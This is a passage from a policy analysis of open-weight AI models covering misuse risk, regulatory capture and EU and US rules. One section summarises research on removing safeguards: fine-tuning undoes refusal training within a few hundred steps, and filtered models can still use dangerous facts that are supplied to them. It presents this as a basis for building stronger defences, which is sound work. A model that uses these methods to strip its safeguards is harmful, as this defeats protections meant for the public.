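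Other barriers remain. AI Frontiers points out that companies that make synthetic DNA can control who buys it, just as fertiliser sellers can watch for bomb-makers. Advocates think governments should strengthen these controls before restricting models, since the controls also work against people who don't use AI.

Alexander argues for patience because he thinks the first AI-assisted bioterror attack would probably be small, and governments would react by banning the models. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks that Wikipedia lists is zero. He expects AI to double the harm an attacker can do long before it increases that harm a thousandfold.

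As he admits, the danger is that AI might improve so fast that no one attempts an attack during the warning period. An illustration with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. If each took four months, the whole increase would take 40 months. If serious attempts happened at random once a year on average, the chance of seeing none in that time would be

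e^(−40/12) ≈ 4%

If they happened once every five years, it would be 51%. A ban after the first attack would stop new releases, but everyone would still have their existing copies. Alexander's approach is therefore reasonable only if each new open model is only slightly more capable than the last.

### Resilience instead of scarcity

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who helped develop the marginal-risk method, oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They think such policies are very hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build powerful AI is already widespread and the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. They also argue that relying on these policies makes society fragile, because if the main defence is that only a few trusted companies have the technology, a single leak can defeat it.

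They want resilience, meaning measures that limit the damage no matter who has the model. In their example, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from phishing, but an email provider can see that a suspicious message is going to thousands of people. The same problem affected defenders at Hugging Face when commercial guardrails could not distinguish its investigators from attackers.

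Epoch's Firefox study gives this approach some support. Its main advice is to shorten the time between publishing a security fix and delivering it, which would protect users against open models, closed models and human experts. Mozilla also fixed a separate flaw that the attacks on the most recent versions relied on, after Ament and colleagues reported it, and neither step required anyone to withdraw GLM-5.3.

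But resilience takes time to build, and people who want to withhold a model are often trying to allow for that time. Mozilla's record April came while Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview. Withholding models and building resilience conflict only when a government or lab treats withholding as a substitute for better defences, or when a restriction keeps the tools from the people who build those defences. The case for doing both is stronger in biology, where producing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than shipping a browser update.

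### Use that nobody can see

Some advocates warn that restrictions would push people towards models that no one monitors. That depends on where people run open models. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish between a user's own machines, general cloud services, and companies that specialise in hosting models. The model's developer can't normally see what happens on any of them, but the specialised hosts know which models they run, so they could work with developers to look for misuse.

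A ban would affect those hosts first. Criminals could keep private copies or use a foreign host, so the authorities might see less of what they do than before.

This is a good argument against banning a model that is already public, but not against withholding the next one, because everyone who uses a closed model has to go through a service that can monitor them. Publishing the weights makes unmonitored use possible. Saxe thinks this privacy could transform organised cybercrime, since a small group could direct teams of AI agents through every stage of an attack without a provider noticing.

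The benefit of keeping users on hosted models is also mostly theoretical so far, since none of the hosts in Epoch's study intervened. Hosts may have more influence over the largest models, because people can run smaller ones without renting chips. Kimi K3 needs about 20 H100s just to hold its weights, so few criminals could run it at home, and a cloud company could ask for identification before renting out that many chips.

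### Concentration as a danger in itself

Advocates of open weights object that withholding them leaves everyone dependent on the companies that hold them, even if it reduces misuse. AI Frontiers calls this dependence "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies must "rent their digital plows" from a handful of firms. Alexander expects open weights to be unsustainable in the long run, but thinks they could decide whether people end up as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

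The objection is more serious for models that can hack, because the more dangerous a model would be in public hands, the more power it gives a company that keeps it private. A lab with the only model that can break into most systems would have an advantage over its rivals, its customers and perhaps its government. Anthropic chose the partners for Mythos Preview, which determined whose software the model checked first, and nobody outside the company had a right to be included.

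Publishing the weights is only one way to deal with this. A law could instead require labs to give such models to several independent institutions, including public ones and the maintainers of widely used free software. That would spread the power without giving the model to every criminal, though someone would still have to choose the institutions.

The benefit of publishing a frontier model, like the risk, depends on how much it adds to what people already have. Open models about six months behind the frontier already give people something to fall back on if a lab cuts them off. Publishing a frontier model would give them only the improvement over that fallback, just as it would give attackers only the improvement over the models they already have. For a business using AI to write software or answer customers, that improvement may be worth little. It matters much more to someone who fears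 that a lab will use its lead against others, but that is also the case in which the lab's model is most dangerous to publish.

### Safeguards that might survive release

The choice between openness and safety would be easier if developers could publish a model that no one could make dangerous. Refusal training doesn't achieve this because it leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers can undo existing safeguards of this kind within several hundred fine-tuning steps, and often in far fewer.

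O'Brien and colleagues removed documents that might teach dangerous biology from the training data of several models. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. A simple program first looked for suspicious terms and passed more than 90% of the documents. One version of the filter discarded all the rest. In the other, a small AI model checked some of them and kept those that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

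The researchers tested the models with biology questions that experts consider related to weapons but harmless in themselves. The filtered models did badly on these but as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. They still did badly on the biology questions after up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best alternatives withstood. An attacker can fairly quickly recover knowledge that a model has been trained to withhold, but has to teach a filtered model from the beginning.

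This is the most promising result so far, but it has clear limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped. But no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. The models were also tiny by current standards. A model with trillions of weights and strong reasoning might work out some of what its developers had removed.

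Another approach, studied in the research by AE Studio and Anthropic that Amodei mentioned, is to train a model in separate modules. If dangerous knowledge collected in one module, a developer could remove that module before publishing the rest and keep the full model for approved users. Anthropic's researchers tested a related method, selective gradient masking, on a small model in December 2025. They steered biology knowledge into a chosen set of weights during training, then deleted those weights. Restoring the knowledge took about seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did with a common method that suppresses knowledge after training. A user could still give the model the missing information, as with filtering.

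Both approaches suit biology better than hacking. A model can be a good assistant for most purposes without knowing much about dangerous viruses, but it's hard to see how it could be an excellent programmer without understanding software flaws. Developers could at least refrain from training open models specifically to attack software, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3. That would probably reduce the danger only somewhat, since models that get better at programming tend to get better at hacking too.

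### The findings that should move each side

Advocates of open models should take GLM-5.3 more seriously than the threats people described in 2023, because it made a real kind of attack cheaper in a controlled experiment and its developer can do nothing about the copies already downloaded. Advocates can no longer answer every safety concern by calling the evidence speculative. The Hugging Face case also doesn't show that defenders need the newest model to have open weights, since an older one was enough.

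American labs can gain little time by acting alone, which weakens the case for restriction. Companies like Mozilla used the almost five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 to fix software, which made the delay valuable. The same delay provides much less safety if the lab doesn't give defenders access to the model. It is also hard to justify treating today's open models as proven biological threats when the best trial found no clear advantage for beginners.

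It would be especially useful to have a record of real attacks that shows which model was used and whether a closed provider's safeguards would have stopped the attack. It would also help to repeat the laboratory trial with the open models of late 2026. If beginners did much better with those models than with a search engine, the case for withholding the next generation would be far stronger, even if withholding it delayed access by only a few months. If they still did no better, the case for restriction would rest mainly on hacking, where fixing software flaws faster can prevent much of the harm.

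## Do safety rules protect the largest firms from competition?

Tests before release might keep dangerous models off the market, but they might also shut out competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a rush of state rules that he said was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

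### The charge and the reply

Anthropic and OpenAI sell the closed models that customers would have to buy if good open models became scarce. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that both companies, like Google, already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers would face "a much steeper climb".

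Mike Masnick of Techdirt (2026) fears that mandatory testing would turn into box-checking that only the largest companies can manage. He is more suspicious of Amodei's call for action against distillation. Because a test would catch a dangerous model however its developer had built it, Masnick thinks the crackdown would only hurt cheaper competitors. This overlooks Amodei's stated aim of stopping China from catching up with the American frontier, which a safety test can't do. Still, a crackdown would shelter Anthropic from cheaper rivals, whatever the motive.

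According to Kahn, Amodei responds that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover only models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, it would also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

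If testing a model cost $5 million, an invented figure, it would take a quarter of the revenue of a startup that earns $20 million a year, but that startup would be exempt. A company just above the $500 million line would spend 1% of its revenue, and Anthropic, at its summer rate of $65 billion a year, would spend less than 0.01%. The exemption protects the companies that the expense would hurt most, but the smallest company still covered would spend about 130 times as large a share of its revenue as Anthropic.

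Anthropic raised its proposed revenue cut-off from around $100 million in an earlier proposal to $500 million. A company that wanted to crush startups would be unlikely to exempt more of them. But most startups are not Anthropic's main competitors. Meta, Amazon and Nvidia all publish weights and are far too large for the exemption, so it doesn't address the complaint that safety rules could discourage open releases by big companies.

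Kahn compares AI with restaurants. Large chains find it easier to comply with San Francisco's food safety rules, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison works for rules that any careful developer can follow, but not for rules that an open developer can't, because a restaurant can pass an inspection without becoming a different kind of business.

### Why a motive doesn't refute an argument

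Anthropic would profit if governments believed that open models were dangerous. That tells us nothing about whether they are. It does affect how much Anthropic's word is worth, which probability theory expresses like this:

odds after a warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of it if the danger is not real)

Suppose a company with something to sell would warn of a danger 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it weren't. Its warning multiplies the odds that the danger is real by only about 1.1. If an organisation with nothing to sell would warn 60% of the time when the danger was real and 10% of the time when it wasn't, its warning would multiply the odds by six. These numbers are invented, but they show why a self-interested warning is weak evidence for a danger, though not evidence against it.

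Suspicion of the labs' motives is a good reason to look for evidence from other sources. There is plenty on hacking, because British and American government testers and Epoch AI have all examined open models themselves. Suspicion should count for more on biological weapons, where the decisions to add stronger protections rested largely on the labs' own judgement.

### What would show capture

Regulatory capture has to be judged by the rules and by how companies try to shape them. A clear sign would be a rule that spared its sponsor's product but restricted an equally dangerous rival. Anthropic's public proposals contain no such rule. Axios reports that Amodei wants a federal agency that could block any frontier model from its first day, including Claude. Axios also reports that in Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill with independent tests every six months and civil penalties, while OpenAI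 endorsed a version without them.

The history of California's SB 1047 doesn't fit the charge well either. OpenAI and Google both opposed the bill in 2024, although it offered a good opportunity to burden developers of open models. After winning amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Another sign would be a company asking for one thing in public and another in private, and here the evidence is worse for the labs. The *New York Times* reported in July that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese models, while both publicly opposed a ban. Amodei has said that Anthropic will put "substantial financial backing" behind its proposals. Open spending on lobbying is normal, and the companies on the other side have far more money, but the spending is a reason to keep checking whether the labs' private positions match their public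 ones.

Who runs the regulator also matters. Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body whose board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI, according to Fortune (2026). In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis says the body could apply its rules to both open and closed frontier models and, if necessary, coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write that the White House was reviewing a similar plan in July.

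A joint slowdown might be good for safety. Willison notes that 1,324 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, signed a letter in July asking the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of frontier AI development. But labs that agree to slow down together also compete less with each other. A body funded by the labs would need strong outside supervision before anyone else had reason to trust it with the power to coordinate a slowdown.

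The law firm Mishcon de Reya takes a reasonable middle position in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). It supports testing by capability and exempting smaller developers, but thinks the labs shouldn't set the thresholds alone. On current evidence, the charge of regulatory capture is fairly strong for measures that protect the labs from Chinese competitors, but weak for tests that would also bind the labs.

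### Who signed the July letter, and what they sell

Supporters of open models have commercial interests of their own. Nearly all the organisations on the full list of signatories that Microsoft published in August have something to gain.

| Signatories | Examples | What open models do for them |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of chips and servers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell | Create more buyers for hardware |
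| Cloud companies and model hosts | Amazon, CoreWeave, Together AI, Fireworks AI | Bring in fees for running models that others paid to train |
| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, General Catalyst | Cut costs at startups they part-own |
| Companies that build on models | Replit, DoorDash, Perplexity | Lower their bills and strengthen their hand with closed labs |
| Developers of open models | Meta, Mistral, Prime Intellect | Would suffer directly from restrictions |
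| Non-profits | EleutherAI, the Linux Foundation | Support their mission, though companies fund much of the Linux Foundation |

The letter also has fewer independent backers than its list of names suggests. Huxiu's *微软等25家机构联名公开信支持开放权重AI模型* (2026) points out that one of the original 25 signatories, the American Innovators Network, is a lobbying group that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator set up in 2025, and that both of them signed separately. Another signatory, Atreides Management, is the investment firm of Gavin Baker, whose attack on Anthropic prompted Amodei's post in August. Mozilla and Interconnects, which publish some of the most widely read analysis of open models, also signed.

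When Microsoft backed Meta's Llama 2 in 2023, a reporter asked why it would support a competitor to OpenAI, its partner. A spokesperson answered that giving developers a choice of models would help Microsoft remain the go-to cloud platform for AI, according to a note in NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*.

Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, is cynical about the motives of nearly everyone involved, because closed startups need to defend their valuations and academics, himself included, need open models for their research. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face proposed a settlement in which OpenAI would give $100 million. Artzi says the money would go to Hugging Face's own platform, not to open source in general.

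None of this makes the signatories' arguments wrong, just as Anthropic's profits don't make its warnings wrong. Nagle and Yue's prices and the UK institute's hacking tests are useful whoever benefits from them. But the signatories' requests deserve the same scrutiny as Anthropic's. The signatories want the government to expand access to compute for startups and researchers, which in practice would mean spending public money on Nvidia's chips or the cloud companies' data centres.

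Nvidia also has to please both the American and Chinese governments. In July its chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared a letter that presented open-weight models as a foundation for American leadership, but he had also called Chinese open models "excellent". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post to warn the AI industry*, observes that this put him closer to Beijing's position than to OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Nvidia has good reason to want capable models to be available everywhere it wants to sell chips.

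### How neutral rules can burden open developers

A law can set the same requirements for open and closed models and still burden open ones much more. Three kinds of rules most often have this effect.

**Compute thresholds.** Lawmakers favor training compute because a developer can calculate it before release, but it is a rough guide to danger. Kimi K2.5 came close to matching GPT-5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ training calculations, so a threshold of 10²⁵ would have covered GPT-5 but not Kimi K2.5. A fixed threshold also covers more developers over time. If the training runs of Kimi's developer, Moonshot, grew 4.3-fold a year, the average rate for notable models, they would have passed 10²⁵ in under five months.

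Anthropic (2026) suggests that lawmakers may eventually need a capability threshold, because training a dangerous model may take less compute in the future. This makes sense for safety, but it would also extend the rules to the open developers who compete by getting more out of fewer chips.

**Duties to monitor and correct.** The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, fix it and shut it down. Nobel and colleagues argue that SB 1047 included monitoring and other duties after release that open developers couldn't fulfil. The bill's final version partly addressed this objection, since its shutdown requirement applied only to copies under the developer's control, but developers still had to take reasonable care that modified versions would not help cause catastrophes.

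Whether open-weight developers can comply with a safety law depends largely on how it is drafted. They can report every serious incident they hear about, but they can't promise to detect them all. California's later law, SB 53, mainly requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents, which open-weight developers can also do.

**Liability for modified models.** According to Mishcon de Reya, no precedent settles whether a company would be negligent if it released an open-weight model that later enabled a large attack. A hypothetical example shows why this worries developers. If a model has 10 million users and legal claims are expected to cost $1 per user, a closed developer can add $1 to each customer's bill. An open developer that serves 1 million of those users, while other hosts serve the rest, would have to add $10 to each customer's bill to cover all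 the claims.

Broad liability would lead many companies to stop publishing weights, but with no liability at all, developers would have less reason to test a model before releasing it. A narrower rule could hold them responsible for harm that they could have foreseen, for instance by testing a version fine-tuned for malicious tasks, and cheaply prevented. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) would put more of the duty on companies that provide access to models, since they can see how customers use them. That would work for hosted models, but not for a copy on a criminal's own machine.

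### The European Union's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, combines an exemption for open models with a compute threshold. Developers of general-purpose models must normally write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

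Open-source developers are exempt from the first two. To qualify, they must publish the model's weights and information about its design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or impose limits based on the number of users. Licences with revenue limits, like those on Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open, would probably not qualify either.

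The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of a model above that threshold, open or closed, must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The developer can contest the presumption with the Commission, which can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

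Apertus, the Swiss public model, took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations and has a permissive licence, so it keeps the exemption. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵

That is well over the EU's threshold, so the model would not be exempt even with a better licence. GPT-6 Astra used about 94 times the threshold amount of compute, so the threshold is now far below the frontier. A successor to Apertus with 60% more compute would have the same kinds of duties as OpenAI's best model.

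Some of those duties make little sense for open weights. Weights that anyone can download don't need protection from theft, and Meta can't report incidents it never hears about. Developers can still test models before release. It is harder to say whether the Commission will accept guardrails as a way of reducing risk when any user can remove them. If it won't, developers of the most capable models may have to keep them closed in Europe.

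The Commission's guidelines are generous to people who adapt models. Someone who modifies a model normally takes on the original developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1, that threshold is about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, roughly twice what it took to train Apertus from scratch. Hardly anyone who fine-tunes a model will use nearly that much.

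Nobel and colleagues criticise the Act for oversimplifying openness. But the Act is mildly reassuring on whether safety rules protect the largest firms, because open developers below the threshold have fewer duties than closed ones. They lose that advantage above the threshold, which is the same for universities as for far richer companies.

### What the US government has done

American policy on open weights was permissive before 2026. In July 2024, NTIA advised the government to collect evidence about the most capable open models, compare it with agreed warning signs, and restrict weights only if the evidence justified it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged open models. The plan let developers choose between open and closed release and treated American open models as a way to gain influence abroad.

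Kimi K3 changed the argument in July 2026, because the best open models were now Chinese and close to the frontier. On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Kimi's developer, Moonshot, had distilled Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then raised the possibility of sanctions and of adding companies to the Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to them. According to Huxiu, he also considered making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

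A real ban would have been legally difficult. Stout explains that the Entity List restricts exports to a company but doesn't stop an American from downloading its model. The export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can get freely. A ban under emergency economic powers would have run into an exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on in 2020 to block parts of the first Trump administration's action against TikTok. Restrictions on government purchases and commercial services had a better chance.

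Stout thinks a ban would have given a few American firms "a legally protected moat". In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei agreed that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. The administration had not imposed a general ban by mid-October, although the government restricted its own purchases of Chinese models.

Officials can discourage the use of a model without banning it. According to Stout, Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, predicted that the administration might create vague "regulatory risk" around Chinese models. A company's lawyers might then advise against using the models even though they were legal. Stout objects that this would be protectionism without the proof that trade law normally requires, such as evidence of dumping (sales below cost that damage a domestic industry). Predatory pricing also usually requires a way to recover the losses later, which is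 hard for a lab that has already given its model away.

The main federal policy on testing began with an executive order in June 2026. The order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. In October, a Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argued that the policy had become a licensing system in practice, because the government had also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and delayed a wider release of GPT-5.6.

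The version of the framework that officials discussed in August exempts American open-weight models. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the largest closed labs had captured the regulators, because those labs would bear a burden that Meta, Nvidia and Amazon avoid. If Meta, Nvidia and Amazon lobbied for the exemption to avoid safety tests, that would be capture in favour of open models. Outsiders can't easily find out whether they did, because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, The Information reported.

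On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on Chinese open models. They warned that American companies were adopting the models because they are cheap and easy to customise, and that removing them later would take years. One of their examples is DoorDash, which signed the July letter. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, they want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and to build up American open models. The chairmen object to the models' Chinese origin, not their openness, and their proposed rules would help American open developers as well as closed labs.

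### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Members of Congress had made three major proposals by 4 December, none of them yet law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes how each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Blocking an open-weight model is useful mainly before release, so a cautious regulator would have reason to examine it more closely than a closed model, which it could stop later.

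Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so it is probably the easiest of the three for open developers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before anyone could lawfully release an advanced model in the United States, including by publishing its weights. A long wait for approval could use up much of the short period in which an open developer's model is the best available.

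The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This is narrower than liability for everything a criminal does with a model, which should reassure people who publish weights. But the effect on them depends on whether a model still counts as theirs after someone else fine-tunes it. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, several times as long as open models have recently needed to catch up with closed ones.

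None of the three would override stronger state laws. A closed lab can refuse customers in a state whose rules it can't meet, but a developer who publishes weights can't keep copies out of a state such as Massachusetts. An open developer may therefore have to meet the strictest state's rules or not publish.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would override some state laws. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

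The draft is much milder than Amodei's June proposal for an agency that could have blocked a release immediately. Open developers could also comply with it fairly easily, since the government would have to prove its case in court before stopping them. These terms are hard to reconcile with Sacks's claim that Anthropic wants to regulate its competitors out of business. The draft fits better with another kind of capture, in which an industry helps write rules too weak to restrain it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.
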